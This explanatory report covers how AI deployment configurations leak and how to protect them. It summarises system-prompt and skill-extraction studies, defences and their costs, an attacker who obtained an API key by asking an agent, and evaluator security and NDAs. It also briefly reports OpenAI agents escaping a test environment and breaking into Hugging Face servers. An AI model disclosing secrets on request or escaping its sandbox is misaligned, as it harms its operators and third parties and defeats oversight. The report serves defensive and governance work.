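Wu, Wu and Zheng (2025), in *An Empirical Study on the Security Vulnerabilities of GPTs*, tested the 96 top-ranked GPTs, which are customized versions of ChatGPT that people offer in OpenAI's store. A single plain request extracted the instructions of 80% of them. The researchers tried other techniques on the remaining 19, and the best one worked on 16. They also asked for details of 40 custom tools and 24 uploaded knowledge files, and every attempt succeeded. They cite an earlier study of the top 10,000 GPTs, which found nearly 90% of system prompts exposed.

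*Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks*, published in June 2026, reports the results of querying 1,200 applications on six commercial platforms, including OpenAI's store and platforms run by ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent. The researchers judged that 1,064 of the applications (89%) had leaked, and the leak rate was at least 81% on every platform. They asked the developer to confirm the text where they could. Otherwise, they required consistent content in at least seven of ten repetitions and had two people check the logs.

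About 52% of the leaking applications contained an instruction not to reveal the prompt. Such instructions therefore often fail, but they may still prevent some leaks. Nobody could read the prompts of the applications that did not leak, so it is unknown how many of them contained a similar instruction.

*Just Ask* reports the most dramatic result, success on all 41 commercial models tested, but this result should also be discounted the most. The models included GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, which were current in January 2026. Raising the threshold for success from 0.7 to 0.8 lowers the rate to 73%, and raising it to 0.85 lowers the rate to 46%. The agent obtained actual prompt text only from Grok. For 68% of the models, it recovered little beyond a basic identity and generic guidelines about being helpful and harmless. Zheng and colleagues reached the models through an interface for programmers,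 where many probably had no system prompt from a deployer. Without one, a model can only describe how its developer trained it to behave.

The tests on finished products are more informative. Across five coding and search assistants, the extracted text had an average similarity of 0.70 to a reference prompt. For Google's Gemini CLI, a coding tool whose real prompt is in its public source code, the similarity was 0.87.

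Li and colleagues reported more modest results in November 2026. They tested 150 prompts on GPT-4o, by then an old model. Their new attack recovered 31% of the key terms on average, compared with 20% for the best older attack. Extraction was harder when prompts were longer and included more tools and rules, and when the product showed only its final answer. On six agents that operate a phone, browser or computer, the new attack recovered between 4% and 77% of the key terms, while most older attacks recovered none.

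These findings are compatible because getting a product to reveal the gist of its prompt is usually easy, but getting a long prompt complete and correct is much harder. None of these studies tested models as recent as GPT-6.2 or Claude Fable 5.2, which may resist extraction better. Most of the deployed applications came from stores where anyone can publish, and a large insurer would probably take more care to protect its prompt.

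Attackers can also target skills, which are reusable packages of instructions, tools and resources for agents. *Black-Box Skill Stealing Attack from Proprietary LLM Agents* (2026) tested commercial agent platforms and concluded that outsiders can often extract skills easily.

### What defences achieve and what they cost

The simplest defence is a sentence in the prompt forbidding disclosure. Zheng and colleagues tested this on four leading models, using known prompts, and found that the average similarity between the extracted text and the real prompt fell only from 0.72 to 0.68. For Claude Opus 4.5, it rose slightly. A long description of known attacks lowered the average to 0.59.

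Li and colleagues got a better result from a plain instruction when they counted key terms. Their attack's recovery rate for those terms fell from 50% to 15%, although overall similarity fell only from 0.81 to 0.73. The instruction seems to protect details better than the gist, which is useful if the company cares about the details. But the attackers in this test didn't try to get around the instruction.

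How a company words the instruction also affects how much leaks. In *Evaluation and Hardening of LLM System Instructions Against Extraction via Encoding Attacks*, Sahu, Samanta and Soosahabi (2026) tested 46 prompts that models had refused to disclose when asked directly. When the researchers requested the same prompts in a particular file format, GPT-4.1-mini leaked at least a fragment or paraphrase of 96% of them. After a reasoning model rewrote the prompts to include explicit confidentiality rules, the rate fell from 96% to 63% for GPT-4.1-mini and from 61% to 4% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Rewriting in advance adds almost nothing to running costs. *PSM* (2025) automates a similar process and rejects rewrites that make the product worse at its normal work.

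A company can also filter the model's answers. *System Prompt Extraction Attacks and Defenses in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a filter that replaces any answer containing the prompt, or a long enough piece of it, with a refusal, but paraphrases can get through. In tests reported in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, filtering reduced exact copies to between 0% and 19%, but attackers' reconstructions still had a similarity to the prompt of between 0.33 and 0.63.

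Stronger protection has tended to make products worse. SysVec, for example, replaces the readable prompt with numbers inside the model that are meant to produce the same behaviour. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks in Real-World LLM-Based Applications* compared it with added instructions on Llama 3.1 8B, scoring both leakage and usefulness out of 10. SysVec cut leakage to 1.1, compared with 5.6 to 7.1 for the instructions, but its ordinary answers scored 4.4 for usefulness, compared with more than 7 for the instructions. The paper's own defence, AREA, gave similar protection and was over a third more usable than SysVec and a related method. Both SysVec and AREA need access to the inside of the model, so the insurer could use either on a model it rents only if the developer offered it.

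The insurer could install AdvGuard, the defence proposed in *Detecting and Mitigating Query-Based System Prompt Leakage Attacks*, which looks for chains of similar queries from users. Against two attacks that adapted to the product's replies, it cut exact recovery of the system prompt from between 73% and 95% to at most 1%, though only on four small open models. It added an average of 33 milliseconds per query and handled about 22 queries a second, compared with 35 to 39 for simpler filters. It also wrongly flagged up to 3.4% of harmless queries. When it flags a chain, it blocks the rest of the session, which could infuriate a customer who keeps rephrasing a question about a burst pipe. The tests excluded attackers who spread their queries over several accounts, which a determined rival would do.

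### Leaks by other routes

Volunteers keep public collections of leaked prompts, so others don't have to repeat the extraction. Researchers also use these collections as data. Li and colleagues drew on three of them for their most realistic prompts, and *PromptKeeper* took 79 prompts from a collection of GPT Store instructions. Both treat the texts as genuine. The best support for this comes from Patsakis and colleagues, who compared five leaked Claude prompts with Anthropic's official text and found that four contained most of it, but that is a small sample from one famous company. Many people can repeat an extraction from a popular chatbot and spot a fake, but an entry for an obscure insurance assistant might be outdated or partly invented without anyone noticing.

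The software around a model can also leak configuration details. *When GPT Spills the Tea* (2025) identifies two sources of leaked knowledge files besides a GPT's replies: the data behind its store listing, and the messages between the user's browser and the server. Filtering the model's answers does not prevent leaks from either source.

The biggest exposure of 2026 came from a release mistake, not from trick questions. *Inside Claude Code* reports that on March 30 Anthropic published version 2.1.88 of its coding agent, Claude Code, with a source map, a file that turns scrambled code back into its readable original. InfoQ's *Anthropic Accidentally Exposes Claude Code Source via npm Source Map File* (2026) reports that the security researcher Chaofan Shou found it on March 31. The file exposed about 512,000 lines of code in 1,900 files. Expert Insights' *Anthropic Accidentally Leaks Claude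 Code Source In npm Release Mistake* (2026) lists system prompts and switches for unreleased features among the contents. Anthropic withdrew the package, but people had already copied it more than 40,000 times.

Anthropic blamed a mistake in packaging the release, not a break-in, and said no sensitive customer data or credentials had leaked. Fortune (2026) noted that it had reported only days earlier that the company had left close to 3,000 files publicly accessible in a separate lapse.

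The prompts were probably the least valuable part of the Claude Code leak, because outsiders already had many of them. Zheng and colleagues had got Claude Code to disclose its system prompt with a simple request. When they compared one extracted prompt with text that others had recovered by taking apart the published program, the similarity was 0.94. The leak newly exposed the scaffold's readable source code, which queries would never have revealed in such detail. A deployer can avoid this accident by keeping the scaffold on its own servers, so that the insurer's phone app contains only the screens customers see.

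### Companies that publish their prompts

Some companies voluntarily publish part of their configurations. Anthropic publishes system prompts for its Claude apps, though the leaked versions are several times longer. xAI put Grok's prompt on GitHub in 2025, and the version Zheng and colleagues extracted had a similarity of 0.89 to it. These examples don't show that other deployers could do the same without losing a competitive advantage. Anthropic and xAI also have models that rivals can't copy from a prompt, while the insurer rents its model, so its coverage rules and fraud signs may be much of what distinguishes its assistant.

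OWASP, a nonprofit that publishes security guidance for software developers, lists system prompt leakage among its top ten risks for applications built on language models. It advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret. *Understanding and Mitigating Prompt Leaking Attacks* reports on a travel-planning application whose developer had put the key for a paid map service in the prompt, so anyone who extracted the prompt could use the service at the developer's expense. The insurer should likewise block unapproved payments in its tool code and account permissions, so that the block still works if the prompt leaks or the model ignores it.

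A leaked prompt may also help attackers hijack a product, but it is unclear how much. In one test, Li and colleagues raised the success rate of such attacks from 13% to 77% by including the extracted prompt. But including text from an extraction method that recovered less than 1% of the key terms still raised the rate to 41%. The attacks with extracted text were also worded differently from those without it, which may explain part of the gain.

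### Whether extraction is theft

OpenEvidence's suit against Pathway Medical came closest to testing whether extracting a prompt is trade secret theft. Beck Reed Riden's *ChatGPT 5 and the Next Frontier in Trade Secret Law* gives the filing date as February 26, 2025, in the federal court in Massachusetts. OpenEvidence alleged that Pathway had used stolen credentials and dozens of prompt injection attacks (inputs written to override a model's instructions) to build a "copycat" product. In June 2025, Pathway asked the court to dismiss the case. According to JD Supra, Pathway argued that OpenEvidence hadn't alleged access to any nonpublic information, and that questioning a product through its public interface is lawful reverse engineering.

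OpenEvidence filed an amended complaint in August and dropped the suit in October. Bloomberg Law reported that the dismissal was without prejudice, so OpenEvidence could sue again. It planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity, Pathway's new owner, but Hughes reported in October 2026 that OpenEvidence and Doximity had settled, so the question remains open.

The Weil lawyers writing in Chambers say companies in these disputes have compared their prompts to source code. A software company can sell a compiled program, which only a computer can easily read, and still protect the source code as a trade secret. But the buyer can't get the source code by asking the program for it, whereas most of the applications in the studies above revealed their prompts when asked. Each new study that finds a leak rate above 80% makes it easier for a defendant to argue that a prompt is readily discoverable.

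A plaintiff would have a much stronger case against someone who used stolen credentials than against someone who put clever questions to a public website. The insurer can improve its position by requiring customers to log in and by forbidding extraction in its terms of use.

### What a rival could get from the insurance assistant

Queries can directly reveal only what the model reads. A rival has to infer everything else from the assistant's behaviour, which is usually slow and uncertain. The table shows how this applies to the invented assistant.

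| Part | What a determined rival could get through queries |
|---|---|
| System prompt | Probably the gist, and perhaps much of the wording |
| Tool definitions | Probably the names, purposes and inputs of all six tools |
| Developer's hidden tool instructions | Probably the gist |
| Retrieved data | Whatever the rival's own account can reach, and more if permission checks fail |
| Tool code | Almost nothing directly |
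| Scaffold | Guesses about retries and handovers |
| Classifiers | Examples of blocked content, but not the rules or thresholds |
| Routing | Perhaps some of the requests that trigger a switch |
| Sampling settings | A rough idea, from how much repeated answers vary |

The insurer should assume that a rival can learn its coverage rules and the general nature of its fraud signs. A rival is less likely to get the exact list of signs, because extraction tends to lose details from long prompts. Showing the prompt to an evaluator therefore adds less risk than the insurer might expect, though the insurer still needs a signed agreement to protect its legal position. Leaks by people with authorized access are a separate risk, and they matter more for the parts that queries don't reveal.

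Tool code is the clearest example of a part that queries don't reach. The model receives a description of the cost-estimating tool, sends requests to the tool and gets results back, but the code never enters the conversation. A rival could get the model to disclose everything in its context and still not learn how the tool works. The data behind the tool is less safe. Someone who requested estimates for thousands of different repairs could reconstruct a good part of the supplier's price database, and limiting queries would protect it better than keeping the prompt secret.

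None of the extraction studies tried to recover a classifier's thresholds or a product's routing rules, so the evidence on these parts is mostly indirect. The insurer's retry loop would make them harder to recover. Suppose the output classifier rejects 30% of drafts on some subject, each independently of the others. It causes a handover to a human adjuster only when three drafts in a row fail, which happens 0.3³, or 2.7%, of the time. A rival who sends 1,000 such queries will see about 27 handovers caused by the classifier, but can't distinguish them from those caused by a broken tool or by the prompt's own rules about when to involve an adjuster.

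Routing is also hard to observe, because customers aren't told when they are switched to the second model. A rival could guess where the switches occur by comparing the style of thousands of answers, but it would be guessing about two companies' rules at once.

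## Leaks through evaluators and others given access

A rival who can't get the insurer's tool code by questioning the assistant might still get it from someone who has a copy. Employees, contractors and suppliers may already have copies, and giving one to an evaluator would add another possible source of a leak.

### The RUSI risk categories

The most detailed public list of what can go wrong comes from the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defence think tank. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, divide the security risks of outside access into seven categories:

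- model theft
- capability reconstruction, which means learning enough about how a company built a system to build a similar one
- model manipulation
- jailbreaks and other ways around safeguards
- accidental exposure
- credential compromise, in which an attacker gets hold of an evaluator's passwords or keys
- access persistence, in which access stays open after the work has ended

They treat weaponisation, the use of a model to do real harm, as a possible result of the others.

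An insurer choosing an evaluator has to consider who could cause these kinds of events. A careless evaluator could cause accidental exposure. A dishonest one could help a rival rebuild the assistant or help criminals get around its filters. A hacked evaluator is a case of credential compromise. An employee of the evaluator who later joins a rival could take what they remember with them, and could keep reading the files if nobody closes their account.

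Hurel and colleagues also rate how much each kind of access contributes to each risk. They rate access to system prompts and settings "low" for model manipulation and "medium" for jailbreaks, accidental exposure, credential compromise and access persistence. They give it no rating for capability reconstruction, although another table in their paper links the two. This omission matters little to a developer whose main asset is its model, but more to the insurer, which rents its model.

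A "medium" rating means that the access would meaningfully help an attacker. The ratings don't measure how often leaks happen. The authors drew on published research, reported incidents and the views of 39 experts. They describe the ratings as indicative and some of the threats as hypothetical. Google supported the project, which covered only closed models from leading developers.

### Careless evaluators

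In February 2023 Meta sent its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and the full model, including its weights, ended up on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network. Hurel and colleagues count this as accidental exposure because Meta had done too little to restrict access to the files. But someone must have uploaded them, so a dishonest recipient may be as much to blame as Meta.

Another of their examples is closer to a configuration leak. A company working for Anthropic left a folder open to the public that contained guidance on which websites to use in fine-tuning Anthropic's AI. Like a system prompt, the guidance consisted of written instructions, but for training a model rather than running a product. Business Insider, which reported the lapse, found no evidence that anyone had misused the contents.

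METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, has given the best account of carelessness at an evaluator by disclosing two of its own security incidents from 2026 (METR, 2026). In March, one of its researchers was running AI agents on a personal cloud server that was supposed to require a Google login. The researcher had used AI to write the app, and a fault in it silently turned the login off, leaving the server open to the internet for several days. An attacker found the server and obtained an agent's API key (the password that lets a program use a model) by asking the agent for it.

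Over three weeks, the attacker used the key to consume credits worth about $600,000. METR was slow to notice because its own tests use large amounts of computing and produce many spurious errors. A developer had also given METR the credits for free, so there was no bill on which it could have noticed the extra use.

The damage was limited because the key worked only for public models and the researcher had no access to sensitive data. But the attacker had installed a second key for getting back into the server. If the insurer's tool code had been on that machine, the attacker could probably have taken it too.

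### Dishonest evaluators

The best-known case of testers deliberately giving away access happened in November 2024. OpenAI had invited a group of artists to try Sora, its video generator, before release. Some of them protested against what they saw as unpaid publicity work for OpenAI by putting a tool online that let anyone make videos using their access. OpenAI suspended the early-access programme within hours.

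The artists weren't professional evaluators, and they let others use a product rather than leaking its prompt or code. Their motive is still relevant to evaluations, because a company that checks evaluators only for financial ties to rivals would miss someone with a grievance. OpenAI stopped the leak by turning off access, but the insurer couldn't recall a copied system prompt.

Professional evaluators have a strong reason not to leak deliberately, because few companies would give them access again if they did. This reason is weaker for an individual employee, who can leave, and for a consultancy that does one audit for an insurer and doesn't expect another.

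### Hacked evaluators

METR's second incident began in early May 2026, when METR learned from a tip that hackers were targeting it. They seemed to want money and may have been looking for access to frontier models. They used AI agents to search METR's public systems for weaknesses, tried stolen passwords and attempted to trick staff into revealing their own.

At about the same time, METR accidentally exposed a way to query one of its databases through its public transcript viewer, a website that shows records of what models did in its tests. A bug could have let outsiders see unpublished results. The database was supposed to contain nothing sensitive, but METR had included some sensitive model data by mistake. METR took the query tool offline during its first response to the attack, then restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher eventually found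 and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward.

The hackers had probed the same tool in passing. METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or seen anything non-public, and it believes neither incident exposed sensitive information. This is METR's own account, though it investigated with an outside security firm. It also showed the post to several AI companies before publishing and made minor wording changes in response. But METR had little reason to invent the embarrassing details, and few organizations publish their near misses.

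Evaluators are attractive targets because one break-in might yield several companies' secrets. Hurel and colleagues describe a similar attack in another industry. In August 2025, Google reported that thieves had stolen login tokens from Drift, a chatbot that many companies had connected to their Salesforce customer databases. The thieves used the tokens to take large volumes of data from Drift's customers without breaking into each company separately.

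Contractors create the same kind of risk. In 2026, news reports described unauthorized people using Claude Mythos, a restricted-release Anthropic model, through a contractor. As with Sora, outsiders reportedly used the system, which is different from obtaining its configuration files.

### Employees who join a rival

An evaluator's employee who has read the signs the insurer uses to detect fraud will still know them after changing jobs. AI evaluation is too new to have much of a record of leaks by evaluators, but bank supervision and auditing have well-documented cases.

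In 2014, an examiner left the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, which supervises banks, and joined Goldman Sachs. There he helped advise a bank he had previously supervised and obtained confidential documents from a former colleague still at the Fed. Goldman dismissed him. It paid $50 million to New York's financial regulator in 2015 and $36.3 million to the Federal Reserve in 2016.

The second case involved the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which inspects the work of American auditors. A PCAOB employee joined the accounting firm KPMG in 2015 and brought confidential plans showing which of the firm's audits the board would inspect. Others at the PCAOB later passed on more. KPMG staff used the information to review and improve the paperwork for those audits before the inspectors arrived. KPMG paid a $50 million penalty in 2019.

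In both cases, someone who had changed jobs got new information from a colleague who had stayed. An evaluator therefore has to close a departing employee's account and also limit what the remaining staff can see, since any of them might pass information to a former colleague as a favour.

The KPMG case also shows that an evaluator's own secrets can leak to the company it evaluates. If the insurer hired one of its evaluator's employees, it could learn next year's test questions and adjust the assistant to pass.

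### The OpenAI dismissals

A company's own staff can also get into trouble over what they tell an evaluator. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that a group of its AI agents had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI brought in METR and Redwood Research to assess how the models had behaved (OpenAI, 2026). METR published its report in late August.

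About a month later, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety team. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that Tomek Korbak had been METR's technical contact at OpenAI, Mikita Balesni had also worked on the investigation, and Jasmine Wang was a program manager.

OpenAI said the three had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026) quotes the company as saying it acted after "a thorough investigation". OpenAI told Fortune it had found a pattern of misconduct, but gave no specifics and did not link the dismissals to METR or the Hugging Face incident. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that OpenAI also said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out."

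The researchers dispute this. Korbak says OpenAI told him, though not in writing, that it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang says OpenAI told her it was dismissing her for accessing an executive's email. She says the company had granted her this access for recruiting and that she had asked for its removal when she no longer needed it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. In a joint letter, they denied any wrongdoing in their dealings with METR. They also denied leaking concerns to The Information, a news site, about OpenAI's ability to monitor its Astra model.

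OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell who is right. In these accounts, neither side accuses METR of leaking anything, so the case shouldn't count as a leak by an evaluator. But the three wrote that OpenAI might use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. Even if it doesn't, employees who could be fired for telling an evaluator too much will probably withhold information the evaluator needs. The insurer could reduce this problem by listing in writing which files its contact person may hand over and who decides about the rest.

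### How often evaluators leak

There appears to be no public case of an evaluator leaking a client's deployment configuration. The closest incidents involved a model's weights, a contractor's training guidance, API keys and the use of unreleased products.

The lack of cases is only mildly reassuring. Hurel and colleagues note that companies disclose few incidents and have no comprehensive framework for reporting them. Both the evaluator and its client would have reasons to keep a leak quiet. They might also never find out, because copying a file leaves the original in place. If the insurer's prompt turned up in a public collection, nobody could easily tell whether it came from the evaluator or from a customer who had asked the assistant for it.

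There have also been too few evaluations to establish that leaks are rare. The UK AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025, according to Hurel and colleagues. If none of these assessments leaked and each had the same chance of leaking, the record would still be compatible with a leak rate of about 9.5%, by the same arithmetic as for the 3,000 failed attempts to make the assistant pay out money. Being 95% confident that the rate is below 2% would require about 150 assessments without a leak, or about 300 if only half of all leaks were discovered.

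The bank and audit cases show that people leak even when they work for powerful supervisors and their new employers face large penalties. They also show who leaks and why. But they don't provide the missing rate, because two famous cases can't be used to estimate how many examiners changed jobs and kept quiet, or how many leaked without being caught. Both cases came to light because someone at the company that received the information reported it. If nobody at Goldman or KPMG had done so, the leaks might have stayed hidden.

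Leak rates from banking wouldn't apply directly to AI evaluators. Bank examiners work for large institutions with long experience of keeping secrets, while many AI evaluators are small and new. But AI evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for future work, so they have more to lose from a leak than bank examiners do.

### How much risk an evaluator adds

The insurer needs to know how much more likely a leak becomes if it hires an evaluator. Suppose a secret has a chance *p* of leaking anyway, and the evaluator adds an independent chance *e*. The secret stays safe only if both possible leaks fail to happen, which has a probability of (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*). The total chance of a leak is therefore

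1 − (1 − *p*)(1 − *e*) = *p* + *e*(1 − *p*).

The evaluator adds *e*(1 − *p*) to the chance of a leak, so the added risk is smaller for secrets that are already likely to leak. The numbers in the table are made up, including the 2% chance of a leak through each evaluator.

| Secret | Chance it leaks anyway | With one evaluator | With five evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gist of the system prompt | 60% | 60.8% | 63.8% |
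| Exact list of fraud signs | 20% | 21.6% | 27.7% |
| Tool code | 5% | 6.9% | 14.1% |

Giving one evaluator access barely changes the risk that rivals learn the gist of the prompt, but it raises the risk that they obtain the tool code by more than a third. Five evaluators nearly triple the risk for the tool code. If the concern is leaks to rivals, an insurer therefore has more reason to withhold its tool code than its prompt.

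The list of fraud signs is in a separate row because some leaks are more accurate than others. Customers who question the assistant will usually recover an imperfect version of the prompt, while an evaluator who loses a file exposes the exact text. The insurer should therefore consider how likely each secret is to leak *in the form the evaluator would have it*.

The tool code's total risk of leaking with one evaluator is between 5% and 7%, whether or not the two leaks are independent. If the same hackers tended to rob both the insurer and its evaluator, some of the evaluator's leaks would reveal what had already got out, so the evaluator would add less risk than if the leaks were independent. If the two leaks never happened together, the evaluator would add the full 2 percentage points.

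The values of *p* and *e* are much more uncertain. A company may underestimate *p* because it trusts its own people. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that an xAI employee had exposed an API key on GitHub that gave access to several unreleased Grok models. The Claude Code leak was also a company's own mistake. If the tool code had a 15% chance of leaking anyway, adding one evaluator would raise the total to 16.7%, a much smaller relative increase.

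The damage from a leak matters as well as its probability. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a leak of the prompt would cost the insurer €200,000 and a leak of the tool code €1 million. Giving one evaluator access would then add an expected loss of €1,600 for the prompt and €19,000 for the tool code. The insurer could compare the €19,000 with what it would lose if the assistant made unapproved payments because nobody outside the company had read the code.

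### How evaluators protect what they hold

Evaluators can reduce *e*, and METR has described how it tries to. It sorts its data into four classes, from least to most sensitive. The first is published material, and the second is results and keys for public models. The third covers unreleased models, models with their safeguards turned off and models' hidden reasoning. The fourth covers the most sensitive business information, such as training methods, release dates and internal incidents. METR doesn't mention deployment configurations, but an unpublished system prompt or tool code would presumably belong in the fourth class.

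Only some staff can see the two most sensitive classes of data. METR also isolates its networks, requires strong logins, gives each account as few permissions as possible and monitors its systems for signs of attack. The restriction on staff access worked in the March incident, because the careless researcher had no access to sensitive data. Sorting data by sensitivity worked less well in May, when sensitive records ended up in the wrong database.

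After the two incidents, METR hired a head of security and moved its public websites to a separate environment, so that a mistake there can't expose internal data. It now reviews apps before researchers make them public, has clearer rules against keeping METR's keys or data on personal machines, and uses keys that expire sooner. It has also added spending alerts where it can. These are sensible changes, but a few months without another reported incident wouldn't show how well they work.

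METR holds a SOC 2 Type I certification, a common security credential. A Type I report covers whether an organization's controls are suitably designed on a particular date, not whether staff follow them in the months afterwards. The insurer should therefore ask an evaluator how it enforces its rules as well as whether it has a certificate. A university researcher or a small consultancy may have neither a certificate nor a way to enforce rules.

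Hurel and colleagues recommend further controls, including hardware security keys, logs of each session, accounts that expire automatically and a checklist for when an evaluation ends. They also want companies to assess an evaluator's security before granting access. Contracts can require all of these measures, but they still depend on the evaluator carrying them out.

The evaluator's findings need protection too. Hurel and colleagues rate the risk of accidental exposure as high for evaluation results and medium for system prompts and settings. A fraudster who stole the insurer's tool code would have to work out that estimates below €200 trigger automatic payments, but could read this in plain language in the evaluator's draft report.

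The insurer can also limit the damage from a leak by sharing less. An evaluator checking for unapproved payments, for example, doesn't need the supplier's price database. The evaluator should delete its copies when the work is finished, because the longer it keeps them, the more likely it is that hackers will steal them or careless staff will leak them.

If the insurer uses several evaluators, it can also give each one a slightly different copy of the code, for instance by rewording comments, which don't affect how the program runs. The insurer might then be able to trace a leaked copy to the evaluator who received it. This works less well for a system prompt, because the model processes every word and even a small change could alter the behaviour under test.

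## Non-disclosure agreements and work on the company's premises

An evaluator's precautions protect the insurer only if the evaluator follows them, so companies usually write them into a contract. A non-disclosure agreement (NDA) is a contract in which an evaluator promises to keep a company's information secret and to use it only for an agreed purpose. An NDA costs little and helps the insurer keep its trade secret protection. But it can't undo a leak, and a badly written one can stop the evaluator from reporting the faults it finds.

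Companies seldom publish these contracts, but OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from agreements with organizations that tested its models before release. The insurer's lawyers might well start from similar terms.

### What the evaluator must keep secret

OpenAI's excerpts define confidential information as anything the evaluator learns through the work about the company's business, products, programming techniques, customers, suppliers or technology. The definition also covers the evaluator's work product and the terms of the agreement. A deployment configuration would be covered even if the agreement didn't list its parts.

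A broad definition of confidential information spares the company from arguing later about whether it had marked a particular file as secret. But it also covers the evaluator's findings, so the evaluator would need permission to tell anyone that the insurer's claims assistant paid out on a fake burglary. A fairer contract would list the actual secrets, such as the fraud signs and the tool code, and explicitly exclude the evaluator's conclusions.

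The excerpts make exceptions for information that the evaluator already had, that it received from someone entitled to share it, or that became public through no fault of its own. These exceptions matter because prompts often leak. If a customer extracts the insurer's prompt and posts it online, the evaluator may discuss the posted text, but it shouldn't say whether the text is genuine, because it knows that only from the confidential copy.

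The duty of confidence lasts two years from disclosure, but trade secrets stay protected for as long as they remain trade secrets. This exception avoids the problem in *Analog Technologies*, where the company's protection had expired. However, in the third year the evaluator won't know which parts of an 8,000-character prompt are still secret. The insurer could prevent this by marking the trade secrets when it hands over the prompt.

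OpenAI also treats the outputs of unreleased models as confidential, including those of unreleased "versions and snapshots". An evaluator who tested an early version may therefore have to stay silent about it even after the company releases a later one. The same wording in the insurer's contract would cover any fault in a configuration that the insurer replaced before launch. This reasonably protects unfinished work, but if the only proof that the insurer had launched with a known fault came from the earlier version, the evaluator could not tell anyone about it.

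The evaluator may disclose what a law or court order requires, as long as it tries to limit the disclosure and lets OpenAI take part in the proceeding. This exception doesn't cover information that a regulator requests but doesn't require. In the United States, the Defend Trade Secrets Act protects individuals who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected violation of law. The Act doesn't protect someone who reports a dangerous but legal product, so the contract should name a regulator whom the evaluator may always contact.

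### How the evaluator may use what it learns

Under OpenAI's excerpts, the evaluator may use confidential information only to perform its services for OpenAI. A clause like this would stop an evaluator from building the insurer's fraud signs into its own product or passing them to another client.

Read strictly, the clause would also make the evaluator worse at its job. If the evaluator discovers the automatic payments below €200, it should check the next insurer's assistant for the same fault, but the clause would stop it from using what it learned in confidence. The contract can solve this by letting the evaluator keep general methods and knowledge of types of fault, while protecting the details of the insurer's system. OpenAI does let evaluators reuse their work for research and teaching, provided the use isn't commercial, reveals nothing confidential and has OpenAI's written approval.

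### Review, redaction and delay

Any publication needs that approval. OpenAI says it reviews drafts for confidentiality and factual accuracy, and several evaluators, including METR and Apollo Research, have published reports after such a review. These reviews can catch mistakes. But requiring a company's written approval gives it a veto, even if it never intends to use it, because it can block a report by not answering.

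A company can protect its secrets without controlling an evaluator's conclusions. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. Each company then approved which non-public information METR could disclose, and METR wrote the public report and decided its conclusions.

Companies may also want time to fix a problem before the public, including criminals, hears about it. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include such a period. Without a fixed limit, a company could delay publication for as long as it delayed the repair. Security researchers have dealt with this for years, and Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in other companies' software, normally gives those companies 90 days. The insurer could probably fix the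 €200 payment fault in a week, so a shorter limit would be enough.

A redaction right lets the company remove information from the report. This protects the company when an evaluator doesn't realize that a harmless-looking detail reveals a tool's design. The right is also risky, because the same detail may be both a secret and the best evidence of a fault. The insurer could fairly ask the evaluator to leave out the €200 threshold, because fraudsters would use it, but not the fact that the assistant can cause payments without human approval.

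The wording of a company's right to request removals matters a great deal. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI. They allow OpenAI to request the removal of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. This limit is helpful but hard to enforce, because a company can nearly always find something confidential in an unfavourable passage.

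An evaluator can protect itself with the right to describe the conditions of its work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls this "meta-transparency" and treats OpenAI's agreement to it as essential. It lets Apollo tell readers how redactions affected its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them. By contrast, the 2025 agreement excerpts that OpenAI chose to publish show that the agreement's terms were confidential. Evaluators weren't free to publish those terms, and couldn't necessarily have told readers that OpenAI had to approve their reports.

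Using this right reveals very little of the insurer's confidential information. A sentence such as "the insurer withheld the tool code, so we could not rule out unapproved payments" doesn't help a rival, but it could embarrass the insurer, so the evaluator needs the right in writing before the evaluation starts.

### Staff, disputes and payment

Conflict-of-interest clauses deal with people who have reasons to favour the company or its rivals. Anthropic states in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in it or depend on it financially. A company may also want to approve each person who sees its secrets. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, accepted such a clause in its pilot with OpenAI. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* explains that OpenAI can screen staff for security, confidentiality and conflict-of-interest problems.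 A company could abuse this power to reject its most persistent critic, but requiring written reasons would make that harder.

Cooling-off periods address the risk in the Goldman Sachs and KPMG cases by stopping evaluators from going straight from one company to its rival, but they can quickly leave a small profession short of available people. Suppose each project lasts four months and staff then have to wait a year before working on a rival's systems. A person who moves between companies can do one project every 16 months, so an evaluator that wants to keep six people constantly at work needs 24. A company could shorten the wait for people who saw only a system prompt and keep the full year for those who read the tool code.

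An evaluator can reduce the need for long cooling-off periods by limiting what its people know. Under the strictest rules in METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026), only the researchers directly involved know about an unreleased model or which developer made it, and they discuss it by codename.

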